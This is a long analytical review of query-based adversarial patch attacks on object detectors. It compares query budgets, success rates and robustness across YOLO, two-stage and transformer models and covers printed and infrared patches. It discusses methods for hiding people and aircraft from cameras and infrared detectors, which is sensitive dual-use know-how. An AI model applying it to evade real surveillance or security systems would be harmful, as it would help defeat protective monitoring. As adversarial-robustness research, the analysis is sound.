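The shared map recovers most of the gain on YOLOv3u and less than half of it on YOLOv5u, with far fewer queries per attack. These percentages match a test on 306 aircraft, so the map was apparently built from the same aircraft it was then used to attack. The query count also excludes the scans needed to build the map. An attacker who reused the map on new aircraft would save queries, but this test does not measure how well the attack would work on them.

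### Bbox-Att and the effect of dropping texture

Bbox-Att, published by Tang and colleagues in 2024, is the closest earlier attack. It also uses DE against object detectors for aerial images, but it searches the patch's texture. According to Guo and colleagues, its main ideas are reducing the number of values that describe the texture and designing an objective for the detector's whole output. Guo and colleagues ran it with a sub-patch size of 10 and a patch dimension of 40, which suggests that it searches blocks of texture instead of separate pixels. It gives each candidate one overall score and has no step for saving an improvement on a single aircraft.

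ColorFD's unguided version beat Bbox-Att by 28 percentage points on both YOLO models, so a patch evidently does not need a detailed texture to hide an aircraft. But the two attacks also differ in the number of patches and in how they select candidates, and Guo and colleagues chose the settings for both, so the result does not show that searching position and colour is better in general.

ColorFD's success rate was also about 2 points higher on each model than that of BADEI, which uses gradients. But BADEI attacks through the image background, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much gradients would help in placing squares on the aircraft itself.

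### Searching the outline

A thermal infrared camera records temperature as brightness, so a piece of insulating or cooling material appears as an almost uniform grey or black area. An attacker using such material has no texture to search and can choose only its outline, size and position.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, search for a patch outline that hides a person from an ordinary camera and an infrared one at the same time. They place points around a circle, move them with DE and join them with a smooth curve. Each point has to stay in its own sector, which prevents the outline from crossing itself, and outside a small inner circle, which prevents thin spikes. Each point also has to stay inside the person's body.

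The attack has to defeat two detectors, so a plain sum of the scores would reward it for concentrating on the easier one. For each detector, Wei and colleagues measure progress as

(clean score − current score) / (clean score − threshold),

which reaches 1 when the score falls to the threshold. They then optimise the smaller of the two values. With YOLOv3 as the model for both cameras, this hid 73.3% of people from both detectors, compared with 50.8% when they added the two values. The search keeps 30 outlines for up to 200 rounds, so it can test about 6,000 outlines, each on two detectors.

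To find out whether the outline mattered, they replaced it with simple shapes of the same size in the same place.

| Shape | Hidden from both detectors | Fall in AP, ordinary camera | Fall in AP, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 15.0% | 26.8 | 42.3 |
| Square | 2.5% | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Triangle | 5.8% | 26.0 | 13.8 |
| Searched outline | 73.3% | 99.2 | 74.3 |

This is good evidence that the outline does more than cover part of the person. The control slightly favours the searched outline, because the attack could fit that outline to the position but ran no search for the simple shapes. Searching the position as well raised success to 83.3%. All these figures come from 120 images on which the detector had performed well before the attack.

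*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) supports the same point about outlines, though not about queries. An optimised white shape hid a person from YOLOv3, while simple shapes of similar area left the detector's confidence at about 93–95%.

### Blocks against random blocks

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes patches much more coarsely, dividing each into nine cells that can be on or off. It searches for the pattern of cells and the positions of the patches. The patches are made of warming or cooling paste and can be worn under clothing. Colour hardly needs a search because each patch has a single brightness, and the effect is strongest near black or white and disappears when the patch looks as warm as the body.

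They use particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate, or particle, moves through the space of possible settings. Every particle remembers its own best setting and is also drawn towards the best that any particle has found. Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, use the same method with constants that give

new velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + 0.8 × (own best − current setting) + 0.7 × (swarm's best − current setting).

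Adding the velocity to the current setting gives the next one to test.

Wei and colleagues compared HOTCOLD Block with non-overlapping blocks placed at random. The table shows the share of people that an infrared YOLOv5 missed. Block side lengths are given as percentages of the person's height.

| Number of blocks | Side | Random blocks | Searched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 5.3% | 26.8% |
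| 4 | 12% | 23.9% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 14% | 37.2% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 16% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 7 | 16% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

The search clearly helps when there are a few small blocks, but hardly helps when there are many large ones. On a person 2.5 times as tall as wide, four full blocks with sides 12% of the person's height would cover 14% of the person's box, and seven with sides of 16% would cover 45%. Seven blocks of that larger size hide most people from the detector even when chosen at random. A high success rate for a searched patch therefore means little unless the paper also reports how often a random patch of the same size succeeds.

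Nine cells may also be too few to form an effective patch, however quickly they can be searched. In Wei, Huang and colleagues' two-camera attack, this block design succeeded on 30.8% of images, while their smooth outlines succeeded on 83.3% with the same number and size of patches.

### Successes in the first few queries

AdvIG, the attack in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, reduces the description still further. Two lines take eight coordinates, a triangle six, and an ellipse four numbers. In a test on infrared images with YOLOv3, Tiliwalidi and colleagues report these results:

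| Shape | Numbers to search | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 8 | 93.1% | 71.7 |
| Triangle | 6 | 86.8% | 113.1 |
| Ellipse | 4 | 100% | 2.6 |

One of their tables has 91.3% for lines and 133.1 queries for triangles, probably because of swapped or mistyped digits. They measured 37.3% success and 694 queries for HOTCOLD Block.

The ellipse succeeds after two or three attempts on average, which is too few for a swarm search to improve its guesses. Almost any ellipse in the allowed area must therefore be enough, which suggests that it works by covering a large part of the person. Searching more values also does not always take more queries. One line took 131.7 queries and seven lines took 43.6, although seven lines have seven times as many coordinates. Each extra line covers more of the person, which evidently helps more than the larger search space hurts. *Adversarial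 Infrared Curves* (2023) applies the same kind of swarm search to Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points.

Results from a related attack, AdvGrid, can be used to estimate how much its search contributes. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) uses a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each black or transparent. A genetic algorithm tests 50 grids per round for up to ten rounds, or 500 queries. On YOLOv3, the attack succeeded on 80.0% of targets and used 117.5 queries on average.

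If the 20% of attacks that failed each used all 500 queries and are included in the average, they account for 100 of the 117.5 queries. The successful attacks then averaged (117.5 − 100) / 0.8, or about 22 queries, which is fewer than the 50 random grids the algorithm starts with. The same calculation gives averages between 8 and 20 for the other five detectors in the paper. Most successes would then have come from the first random batch, before the genetic algorithm had combined or mutated any grids.

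The AdvGrid paper's comparison with earlier attacks obscures AdvGrid's result on YOLOv3, because it lists the attack's average over six detectors, 59.7% success and 211 queries. On YOLOv3 alone, AdvGrid had 80.0% success and 117.5 queries, as reported above. The comparison lists HOTCOLD Block at 37.3% and 694 queries, the same figures that the AdvIG paper compares with AdvIG's YOLOv3 results.

These low counts do not apply directly to attacks on ordinary cameras. The infrared detectors in the AdvIG tests had been fine-tuned on only 710 images, all showing people taller than 120 pixels, and may have learned little about partly covered bodies. An attacker facing such a detector could sensibly test a few dozen random shapes first to find out whether a longer search is needed.

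## Why does a detector usually take more queries to fool than a classifier?

Square Attack, the random search that changes one square at a time, offers the closest comparison between the two tasks because different teams have run it on both. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries per photograph to make the classifier ResNet-50 give a wrong label. When Liang and colleagues tested PRFA, they also ran Square Attack against a Faster R-CNN that uses ResNet-50 to extract image features, with the same limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. The attack took an average of 3,786 queries, about 52 times as many, and only lowered mAP from 0.51 to 0.28.

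This gap comes partly from how detectors work and partly from differences in what the two teams counted and how hard their goals were.

### What the two counts measure

SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient, shows a similar gap on the same two models.

| Search | ResNet-50 classifier: average queries | Failed attacks | Faster R-CNN: average queries | mAP left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
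| Square Attack | 73 | 0.0% | 3,786 | 0.28 |
| SignHunter | 129 | 0.1% | 3,987 | 0.39 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues end a run as soon as the classifier's top label changes, and they average queries over successful runs only. Liang and colleagues set a much harder goal, since every returned box has to end up with the wrong class or in the wrong place. They seem to count a failed run as 4,000 queries, their limit per image, because NES hardly affected the detectors and its average is exactly 4,000 on three of the four.

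If the Square Attack runs that ended early took 1,000 queries on average, about 93% of the runs on Faster R-CNN used up the whole budget. In that case, the figure of 3,786 mostly reflects the query limit, and reaching the goal would take more queries. The classifier attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries.

The results are also measured differently. A classifier attack either succeeds or fails on a photograph, whereas a detector attack lowers mAP gradually as boxes shift or disappear. An attacker who wanted to hide only one object could have stopped earlier, so the factor of 52 may be too high for that attacker and too low for one who wants every box to be wrong.

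A classifier trained on ImageNet also has more similar classes to confuse. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so an attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes one terrier for another. COCO, by contrast, has a single class for all dogs. Square Attack's median on the classifier VGG was one query, so the random stripes it starts with were usually enough to change the label.

Near misses like these are less useful to an attacker who must produce a particular label. Croce and colleagues needed a median of 429 queries to make VGG give any wrong label with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. With a randomly chosen target label, the median was 14,407, although the patch was four times as large. On ResNet, the median rose from 438 to 34,775. Changing the goal on a single classifier can multiply the median number of queries by 34 to 79, about as much as moving from a classifier to a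 detector did for Square Attack.

### More boxes, but the same pixels

Liang and colleagues attribute the extra queries to the number of possible boxes. Two pixels at opposite corners define a box, so the number of possible boxes in an image of d pixels grows in proportion to d², written O(d²). They contrast this with O(d) for classification.

The argument goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which compares detection with semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel separately. For an image with d pixels, an attacker has one target in classification (the whole image), d in segmentation and d² in detection. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the same counts. The O(d) in the PRFA paper therefore belongs to segmentation. Correcting it would make the contrast with classification even larger,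 but the number of possible boxes is a poor guide to the number of queries.

Real detectors evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible boxes. A 416 by 416 pixel image contains about 7.5 billion possible boxes, but YOLOv3 evaluates only 10,647. Its three grids have 16, 4 and 1 cells in every block of 32 by 32 pixels, with three boxes per cell, which makes 63 boxes per block. The number of boxes it evaluates therefore grows in proportion to the image's area, as d rather than d². DETR has 100 slots whatever the size of the image.

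The number of boxes also doesn't change how many values the attacker has to search. A colour patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 values whether the target is a classifier or a detector, and one query returns all the surviving boxes. Liang and colleagues describe the computation needed to match every returned box with every real object, which they reduce by comparing only boxes of the same class. This matching runs on the attacker's computer and uses no queries.

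Xie and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attack on more targets need not take more steps. Their attack uses gradients, and each step sums them over all the targets that the model still gets right. With at most 200 steps, it cut one segmentation model's score from 65.5 to 4.1, and with at most 150, it cut one Faster R-CNN's mAP from 69.1 to 5.9. If the number of steps had grown in proportion to the number of possible targets, detection would have needed far more steps than segmentation.

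### Conditions that must hold together

A detector does impose more conditions on a successful attack. For a classifier there is only one, that some wrong class must score higher than the right one. To hide a person from a detector, the attacker needs

sₖ < τ for every candidate box k that would count as detecting the person,

where sₖ is the candidate's score and τ is the confidence threshold. In the earlier street photograph, three candidates fit the person, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.61.

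These replacement boxes can slow progress as the search continues. At first, only the candidate at 0.92 determines the highest score. Once the attacker has lowered it to 0.85, two candidates are level, and a change helps only if it lowers both. Suppose a random change has an even chance of lowering each score, independently of the others. The chance of progress then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and to 1/8 once the third candidate is level too. A search that tests one change at a time would need an average of two queries per improvement at first, then four, then eight. If the three scores always rose and fell together, the average would stay at two.

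The scores of neighbouring boxes probably rise and fall largely together, since the boxes cover nearly the same pixels. Xie and colleagues relied on this to deal with the new region proposals that Faster R-CNN can generate once the image has changed. They raised the IoU threshold for NMS among the proposals from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. They then attacked every proposal that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and scored above 0.1 for that object's class. Most new proposals lay within a few pixels of one they had already attacked, and the detector usually misclassified the new ones too.

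Separate objects share few pixels, so hiding one may do little to hide another. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding each object, independently of the others, it will hide all four objects in an image only 41% of the time. To make the search easier, Lapid and colleagues optimised BBNP's patches on images containing only one person.

Attacking several objects can also enlarge the search if each object gets its own patch. ColorFD, the attack on aircraft detection, searches over about 20 numbers for one aircraft and 80 for four. This increase depends on the number of patches, not the number of possible boxes.

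### Scores the attacker cannot see

An attacker also learns less from a detector's output about whether a change has helped. When attacking a classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues minimise the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a change lowers "dog" from 0.60 to 0.58 and raises "cat" from 0.30 to 0.40. The margin falls from 0.30 to 0.18, a clear sign of progress. An attacker who sees only the top score of each box would see a fall of 0.02 and would not know that the score for "cat" had risen.

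Losing the other class scores could hinder an attack that aims to change the label. It matters less for an attack that hides a person, because the person score has to fall below the threshold whichever class comes second. The missing scores may not explain much of the gap in the Square Attack results either. The objective Liang and colleagues used for all their searches includes each box's runner-up score, so they may have had access to more than the top scores.

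The confidence threshold also increases the number of queries needed for an attack that averages over several views. If the patch already hides the person in one view, the detector returns no score for the person there, so the attacker can't measure small improvements. The attacker still has to query that view, because a change that helps in other views could make the person detectable again in this one.

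### When a larger image matters

The classifiers in these tests take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Liang and colleagues report more than two million values for the images in their GARSDC experiments, about 13 times as many. For an attack that may alter the whole picture, the share of pixels that can affect the result matters more than their total number, although the larger total suggests a much larger search.

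A result by Croce and colleagues makes this precise for a simplified case, a linear classifier with d features that are each on or off. The attacker switches on k features and wants all of them to be among the m most useful. Random search that swaps one feature at a time needs, on average, fewer than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

queries. When k is small compared with d and m, the image size enters this bound almost entirely through the ratio d/m.

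If k = 150 and a tenth of the 150,528 features are useful, the bound is about 10,600 queries. If d grows to two million and a tenth of the features are still useful, roughly as in a sharper photograph of the same scene, the bound hardly changes. If the number of useful features stays the same instead, roughly as with a small object in a much wider scene, the bound rises to about 141,000.

An attacker can avoid many of these extra queries by searching only near the objects. In PRFA's tests on Faster R-CNN, this reduced the average by only 120 queries per image. The limit of 4,000 queries makes the reduction look smaller than it is, but the empty background still does not seem to explain most of the difference in queries between detectors and classifiers. A larger image gives a patch of fixed size more possible positions but does not add colour values to search.

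### Counting every image and view

The largest query counts come from patches that have to work on many images. Their cost follows from a simple product:

queries = iterations × candidates per iteration × images per candidate × views per image.

Reported query counts often include only the first two factors. The table applies the formula to four attacks, using an assumed number of images for BBNP.

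| Attack | Iterations | Candidates | Images | Views | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, one image, VGG (median) | 429 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 429 |
| Sparse-RS, universal patch | 100,000 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 3,000,000 |
| PatchBandit, one image, Faster R-CNN (median) | 8 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 176 |
| BBNP, universal patch, if it uses eight images | 1,000 | 110 | 8 | 1 | 880,000 |

PatchBandit's row follows the earlier recount of its queries, and one more query for the clean image brings the total to 177.

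BBNP's published budget of 110,000 is 1,000 iterations times 110 candidates. Lapid and colleagues do not say how many images they use to score each candidate. Their pseudocode averages over a set of images, but their formula for the detection score divides by the population size, which would fit one image per candidate. The budget would be 110,000 queries with one image per candidate, 880,000 with eight, and 3.3 million with 30, the number Sparse-RS uses.

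The attacker needs several images because a change that helps on one photograph may hurt on another. Suppose a new patch lowers the person's score by 0.02 on average, but the effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over 25 images leaves a standard error of 0.02, as large as the improvement. Reducing the error to half the improvement takes 100 images. An improvement of 0.01 would need 400 images for the same reliability, so small refinements late in a search need especially many queries.

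Croce and colleagues reduce the number of queries by comparing successive patches on the same batch of 30 images, so that differences between images cannot distort the comparison. They also place the patch at a random position in each image, so 30 queries cover 30 images and 30 positions without testing every position in every image.

The variant of PatchBandit that averages over transformed views seems to save queries in another way. Its median on Faster R-CNN is 249 queries, which fits eight iterations of 31 queries plus one for the clean image. Testing each of the 22 candidates once would take 22 queries per iteration, so the other nine suggest that the attack tests only one patch per iteration in additional views. MohajerAnsari and colleagues thus get some information about robustness for 41% more queries per iteration, whereas testing every candidate in ten views would take 220.

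### Universal patches are expensive for classifiers too

Sparse-RS shows how much a universal patch adds to the query count, because Croce and colleagues tested both universal and image-specific patches on the same classifier. With a chosen target label, an image-specific patch for VGG took a median of 14,407 queries. The universal patch had a budget of three million, about 208 times as many, though this ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it compares a median with a full budget. The universal patch was also larger, at 50 by 50 pixels instead of 40 by 40, but it still succeeded on only 70.8% of attempts on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet.

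Lapid and colleagues later ran Sparse-RS on detectors with a similar number of candidates (110,000 instead of 100,000). Its universal patch lowered AP from 100.0 to 41.6 on Tiny-YOLOv3, but only from 72.4 to 64.0 on SSD-L. In both tasks, the attack worked well on one model and poorly on another. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the classifier tests measured how often the patch produced a chosen label, the detector tests measured the fall in AP, and the patches differed in size and placement. But there is no sign here of the large gap between classifiers and detectors found with Square Attack on single images.

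### A detector that took fewer queries

Attacks on a single image can take fewer queries on a detector than on a classifier. PatchBandit needed a median of 177 queries to suppress an image's top class on Faster R-CNN. The closest classifier result is the image-specific Sparse-RS patch on VGG.

| | Sparse-RS on VGG | PatchBandit on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Patch area, share of the image | 0.80% | 0.92% (median) |
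| Median queries | 429 | 177 |

PatchBandit has some advantages in this comparison. It has access to the real objects' locations, and it can enlarge its patch when progress stalls, whereas the Sparse-RS patch stays at 20 by 20 pixels. Croce and colleagues also include failed runs in their median, while MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not say whether they do.

The result still shows that not every detector attack takes many queries. PatchBandit has to fool the detector on only one image, in one view and for one class. Objects of other classes can stay visible, and a wrong label on the target counts as a success, much as it would for a classifier. The patch does have to suppress every box of the top class, including replacement boxes, but this evidently took few queries on Faster R-CNN, while the median on YOLOv5 was 1,079.

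The corrected estimate that PatchBandit uses about 100 times fewer queries than BBNP assumes that BBNP scores each candidate on one image. With eight images, the factor would be about 800. Neither figure shows which search is more efficient, because PatchBandit's patch only has to work on one image, while BBNP's is meant to work on people and scenes outside its training set.

An attacker who used PatchBandit on every image separately, at 1,079 queries per image, would pass 880,000 queries after 816 images, or 33 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. The attacker would also need each frame before starting the search, so this approach wouldn't work for someone about to walk past a camera.

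## Are YOLO, two-stage and transformer detectors equally exposed?

The three types are probably not equally exposed, but the evidence is better for comparing individual detectors than types. A transformer was the hardest detector to fool in both query-based patch studies that included one, and Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage model, was the easiest in both that included it. No study tested more than one transformer or more than one two-stage model, and these models also differ from the other detectors in size, training and settings.

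The first three rows below come from query-based patch attacks. The last two come from related tests on newer models, one with patches trained using gradients on other detectors and one with small edits that use no patch. Each row has its own measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and measure | One-stage | Two-stage | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues (PatchBandit): images with the top class suppressed | YOLOv5 77.5% | Faster R-CNN 89.7% | YOLOS 59.1% |
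| Guo and colleagues (ColorFD, unguided): aircraft missed | YOLOv3u 71.5%, YOLOv5u 70.8% | Faster R-CNN 95.1% | – |
| Lapid and colleagues (BBNP): AP left for people, where lower means a stronger attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 23.2, Tiny-YOLOv4 16.3, YOLOv5s 28.6, SSD-L 37.2 | – | Lite DETR 57.3 |
| Cao and colleagues: images with a fully undetected person, average of eight patches | YOLOv8 38.4%, YOLO11 47.5% | – | RT-DETRv2 43.2% |
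| Navaratnarajah and colleagues: detections removed by one edit inside the box | YOLOv11 7.8% | – | RT-DETR 0.10% |

All seven versions of PatchBandit in the paper's main table succeeded least often on YOLOS (a transformer despite its name), more often on YOLOv5 and most often on Faster R-CNN. Success rates ranged from 53.8% to 61.3% on YOLOS, from 69.8% to 79.3% on YOLOv5 and from 79.6% to 90.0% on Faster R-CNN.

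However, the 89.7% success rate for Faster R-CNN is inconsistent with the score drop of 0.075 listed in the same table. A success requires the score to fall by at least 0.25, so if 89.7% of images had met that rule, the mean and median drops would both be larger than 0.075. Either the column means something else for Faster R-CNN or the rule worked differently, so its 12-point lead over YOLOv5 needs confirming.

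### Faster R-CNN as the easiest target

In Guo and colleagues' tests, every attack worked best on Faster R-CNN. Squares of noise hid 11.3% of the aircraft from it, compared with at most 7.1% from the YOLO models. Two gradient-based attacks, AP-PA and BADEI, hid 89.4% and 94.8% from Faster R-CNN but only 59.0% to 77.6% from the YOLO models. Faster R-CNN's weakness therefore isn't specific to query-based searches.

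Differences in training may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the YOLO models for 50 passes over the aerial images with the Ultralytics framework, and Faster R-CNN for 36 passes with MMDetection. By default, Ultralytics trains on collages that cut off many objects, which could teach a detector to recognize partly covered aircraft. All three detectors had a confidence threshold of 0.3, but the same score may not indicate the same chance of a correct detection for each.

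Two-stage models show no such weakness to attacks on whole images. PRFA, the random search near objects, left Faster R-CNN with about the same mAP as three one-stage detectors. In later tests by Liang and colleagues, PRFA left an mAP of 0.20 for the one-stage model ATSS and 0.41 for DetectoRS, a multi-stage descendant of Faster R-CNN. They suggest that DetectoRS may be more resistant because its filters can switch between sampling closely and widely spaced pixels.

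### Why region probing misfired on Faster R-CNN

ColorFD's colour probing, which confines the squares to each aircraft's most sensitive areas, helped the attack on the YOLO models but lowered the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN from 95.1% to 88.2% (from 387 to 359 of the 407 aircraft).

Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to region proposals, which the attacker cannot see. Recolouring a wing tip could weaken most of an aircraft's proposals without changing the final score, because one good proposal is enough to maintain it. The probe would then rate an important area as unimportant. A one-stage detector has no separate proposal stage, although NMS can hide weakened candidates there too. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

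Their noise control does suggest that the probe picked poor areas. These are the shares of 306 twin-engine jets that Faster R-CNN missed:

| Where the squares could go | Noise | ColorFD |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the jet | 13.7% | 97.4% |
| Areas found by probing that jet | 6.5% | 87.9% |
| Areas shared across jets | 19.3% | 99.4% |

Noise squares involve no search for effective colours, so the differences in that column should come mainly from placement. Noise in the probed areas hid about half as many jets as noise placed anywhere.

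If the probes' errors differ from jet to jet, combining the probes of all 306 jets cancels many of the errors and leaves the areas that matter on most jets. This fits an unreliable signal. The shared areas also restrict the search less than the individual ones, and one of the four squares can still go anywhere. The gain over the unguided search was only six jets, from 298 to 304.

Region proposals may not be the cause of the unreliable signal. The probe will also mislead on any detector whose score is close to 1 and barely changes in response to one small square. If the jets are part of the full set of 407, as the counts suggest, probing lost 29 jets but gained one aircraft among the other 101. If hidden proposals were the cause, they should have led to some losses among those 101 as well.

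### How large the transformer's advantage is

BBNP's best patch left Lite DETR, a lighter relative of DETR, with an AP of 57.3. The highest AP it left on any other detector, at any setting, was 44.1 on SSD-L, so Lite DETR was the hardest target at every setting when measured by remaining AP. But Lite DETR also started with a higher AP. It lost 38.1 points from 95.4, while SSD-L lost 35.2 points from 72.4, so by points lost the transformer was slightly more exposed than this one-stage model.

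The three YOLO models also lose more AP to patches that are barely more effective than noise. Patches from random pixel search lowered their AP by 13 to 20 points, but lowered Lite DETR's by only 7 and SSD-L's by only 5. BBNP patches lowered AP by a further 31 points on Lite DETR, 30 on SSD-L and 45 to 63 on the YOLO models. Part of the gap between YOLO and Lite DETR may therefore come from how well each detects a partly covered person.

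Gradient-trained patches did much worse than BBNP on Lite DETR, leaving its AP at about 86. This is poor evidence that Lite DETR resists such patches. Hu and colleagues' attack uses the same kind of latent space as BBNP, so it could probably have produced a patch that brings AP below 60, but the default settings that Lapid and colleagues used may not suit a transformer. Thys and colleagues designed their patch to lower objectness, which DETR-type models do not output as a separate score.

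Patches made on the other four detectors left Lite DETR's AP at 77 to 80, while a patch made by querying Lite DETR itself lowered it by about 20 points more. That same patch left the three YOLO models with even lower AP, at 44 to 46.

All five detectors were trained on COCO and received images of the same size, which rules out two possible causes of the gap. Model size could still contribute, since the standard Lite DETR is several times larger than the YOLO models tested. The labels may also favour some detectors. Tiny-YOLOv3 has an AP of exactly 100.0 without an attack, which is implausible for such a small model against hand-drawn labels. Its own output probably served as the ground truth for all five detectors. If so, the test measures how closely the output of each of the other detectors still matches Tiny-YOLOv3's clean output.

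PatchBandit's comparison depends more on how each detector assigns scores. For every detector, an attack succeeds only if the target class ends with a score of 0.10 or below. One detector might give a half-hidden boat 0.05 and another 0.20. An operator using a threshold of 0.5 would miss the boat in both cases, but only the first would count as a success. A detector's confidence threshold can also turn a failure into a success. If the detector returns nothing below 0.25, a score of 0.24 is counted as zero.

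### What attention and the lack of NMS might explain

Attention lets a detector combine information from distant parts of an image. A patch on a person's chest might then do less damage, because the head, legs and surroundings still contribute to the detection. YOLOS uses global attention, in which every position can use information from every other. Lite DETR uses deformable attention, which limits each position to a few sampled points, so global attention cannot explain the resistance of both detectors.

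Convolutional detectors also use wide context. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found minimal sets of pixels that were sufficient for a detection, and 62% of these sets extended beyond the detector's box. They report that changing only the pixels outside the box can remove detections from one-stage, two-stage and transformer models.

Global attention can help an attacker. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie et al., 2022) used a patch to draw the attention of all positions to one spot, which stopped DETR from detecting the remaining objects. Deformable attention makes this harder because most positions never attend to the spot under the patch.

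Neither standard nor deformable attention protects a detector against an attacker who has gradients and can change the whole image. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) disrupts the attention inside the model by changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. This cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while random changes of the same size left it at 39.9. The mAP of a large version of DINO, which uses deformable attention, fell from 56.8 to 1.44.

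In the same tests, five DINO models with 48 to 241 million weights kept an mAP of 4 to 6 against one fixed version of the attack, and one with a billion weights kept 11.6. The largest model resisted somewhat better, but size may not be the reason, because it also has a different backbone (the network that extracts image features).

Jayasundara and colleagues point out that older attacks often target objectness scores and region proposals, which DETR-type models lack. This may explain why attacks built for convolutional detectors work poorly on transformers. This explanation applies less to a query-based search, which can use whatever scores the detector returns. They also cite an earlier paper's result that GARSDC, Liang and colleagues' genetic search initialized using other models, cut DETR's mAP to 6.0.

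The lack of NMS should, if anything, make a query-based search easier, because the attacker can see duplicate boxes that NMS would have removed. Another prediction slot might still produce a box for the object when a patch weakens the first slot's prediction. PatchBandit's query counts don't show whether the search is easier, because the median of 290 listed for YOLOS may be a count of iterations. For a faster-growing version, the paper lists 47.5, which can't be a median query count if every run takes 22 queries per iteration plus one for the clean image.

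### Newer YOLO versions and RT-DETR

Recent YOLO versions remain vulnerable. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeatedly optimising patches against YOLOv10 and retraining the detector on them. In the study, retraining restored only part of the detector's performance against the next round of patches. YOLOv10 can run without NMS, so removing that step does not by itself stop patches from working.

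*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches that were not optimised for detectors, combined with natural image noise. mAP fell from 36.7 to 15.9 on YOLOv8, from 45.7 to 25.5 on YOLOv11 and from 36.9 to 20.9 on Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage model, lost the fewest points. The patch alone lowered its mAP by 3.3 points, so most of its loss appeared once the noise was added.

The two tests that include RT-DETR, the fast transformer detector, gave conflicting results. Navaratnarajah and colleagues made a single edit, such as a blur or a small shift, to pixels that the detector had relied on. Edits inside the bounding box removed 7.8% of detections on YOLOv11 and 0.10% on RT-DETR, while edits outside it removed 3.3% and 0.07%. But the edits may have been larger on YOLOv11, where successful edits inside the box covered about 3,000 pixels on average, compared with 163 on RT-DETR.

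Cao and colleagues tested the newer transformer detector RT-DETRv2 with visible patches. This is closer to the attacks in question, but they trained the patches on older convolutional detectors and sent no queries to the target. RT-DETRv2 fell between the two YOLO models for seven of the eight patches. On average, at least one person went completely undetected in 38.4% of images with YOLOv8, 43.2% with RT-DETRv2 and 47.5% with YOLO11.

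## Do these patches work once printed, and against commercial services?

Printed patches found through queries can work in front of a real camera, but the tests cover few objects and mostly short distances. There is even less evidence about commercial object detectors. The most direct test, from 2021, added translucent overlays to image files and did not involve printing.

### What a camera does to a patch

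In a digital test, the attacker controls the exact value of every pixel in the patch. Ink, paper, light and the camera lens all alter a printed patch before it reaches the detector. Printers cannot reproduce a screen's brightest and darkest colours, and lighting shifts the rest. PatchBandit has an optional printable mode that keeps every colour value within set limits.

A camera captures less of a patch's detail when the patch is far away, turned to the side or moving. For a camera with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a patch 20 centimetres wide spans 1,000 × 0.2 / 2 = 100 pixels at 2 metres, but only 20 pixels at 10 metres. If the pattern has 40 cells a side, each cell covers half a pixel at 10 metres, so the camera blends neighbouring cells together. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. If someone wearing the patch walks across the view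 at 1.4 metres a second, 5 metres away, the patch is 40 pixels wide and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears it by 5.6 pixels.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch at different distances, using 540 phone-camera frames. The detector's AP recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. The patch may not have come from a query-based search, but distance blurs a pattern the same way however the attacker found it.

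### Preparing for the camera with EOT

Attackers prepare for these changes by simulating them during the search. In expectation over transformation (EOT), they apply random changes of size, angle, light and noise to each trial image, query the detector with the results and minimise the average score. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, use EOT in UPPA, an attack that hides people from infrared detectors. With N images and L random changes to each, their objective is

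(1 / NL) × Σ score(changed image),

where the sum covers all N × L changed images. They also bend the simulated patch smoothly, to imitate creased clothing and a moving body.

The average can favour a patch that fails badly in one view. Suppose the detector returns even low scores, but the operator acts only on those above 0.5. With patch A, the person scores 0.10 in nine views and 0.90 in the tenth, an average of 0.18. With patch B, the person scores 0.30 in all ten. EOT ranks A first, although only B keeps the score below 0.5 in every view. An attacker who must stay hidden for several seconds might do better to minimise the highest score over all views.

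EOT also takes more queries. On YOLOv5, PatchBandit needed a median of 1,582 queries with EOT and 1,079 without it, and succeeded on 79.3% and 77.5% of images, respectively. By the earlier recount, that is 51 iterations with EOT and 49 without, so nearly all the extra queries went into testing more views per iteration. MohajerAnsari and colleagues measure success on the unaltered image, because a patch can do well on average across simulated views and still fail on that image. The result suggests that EOT did not weaken the patch on the unaltered image, but it does not show whether EOT helps the patch survive printing.

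### A bottle and four model aircraft

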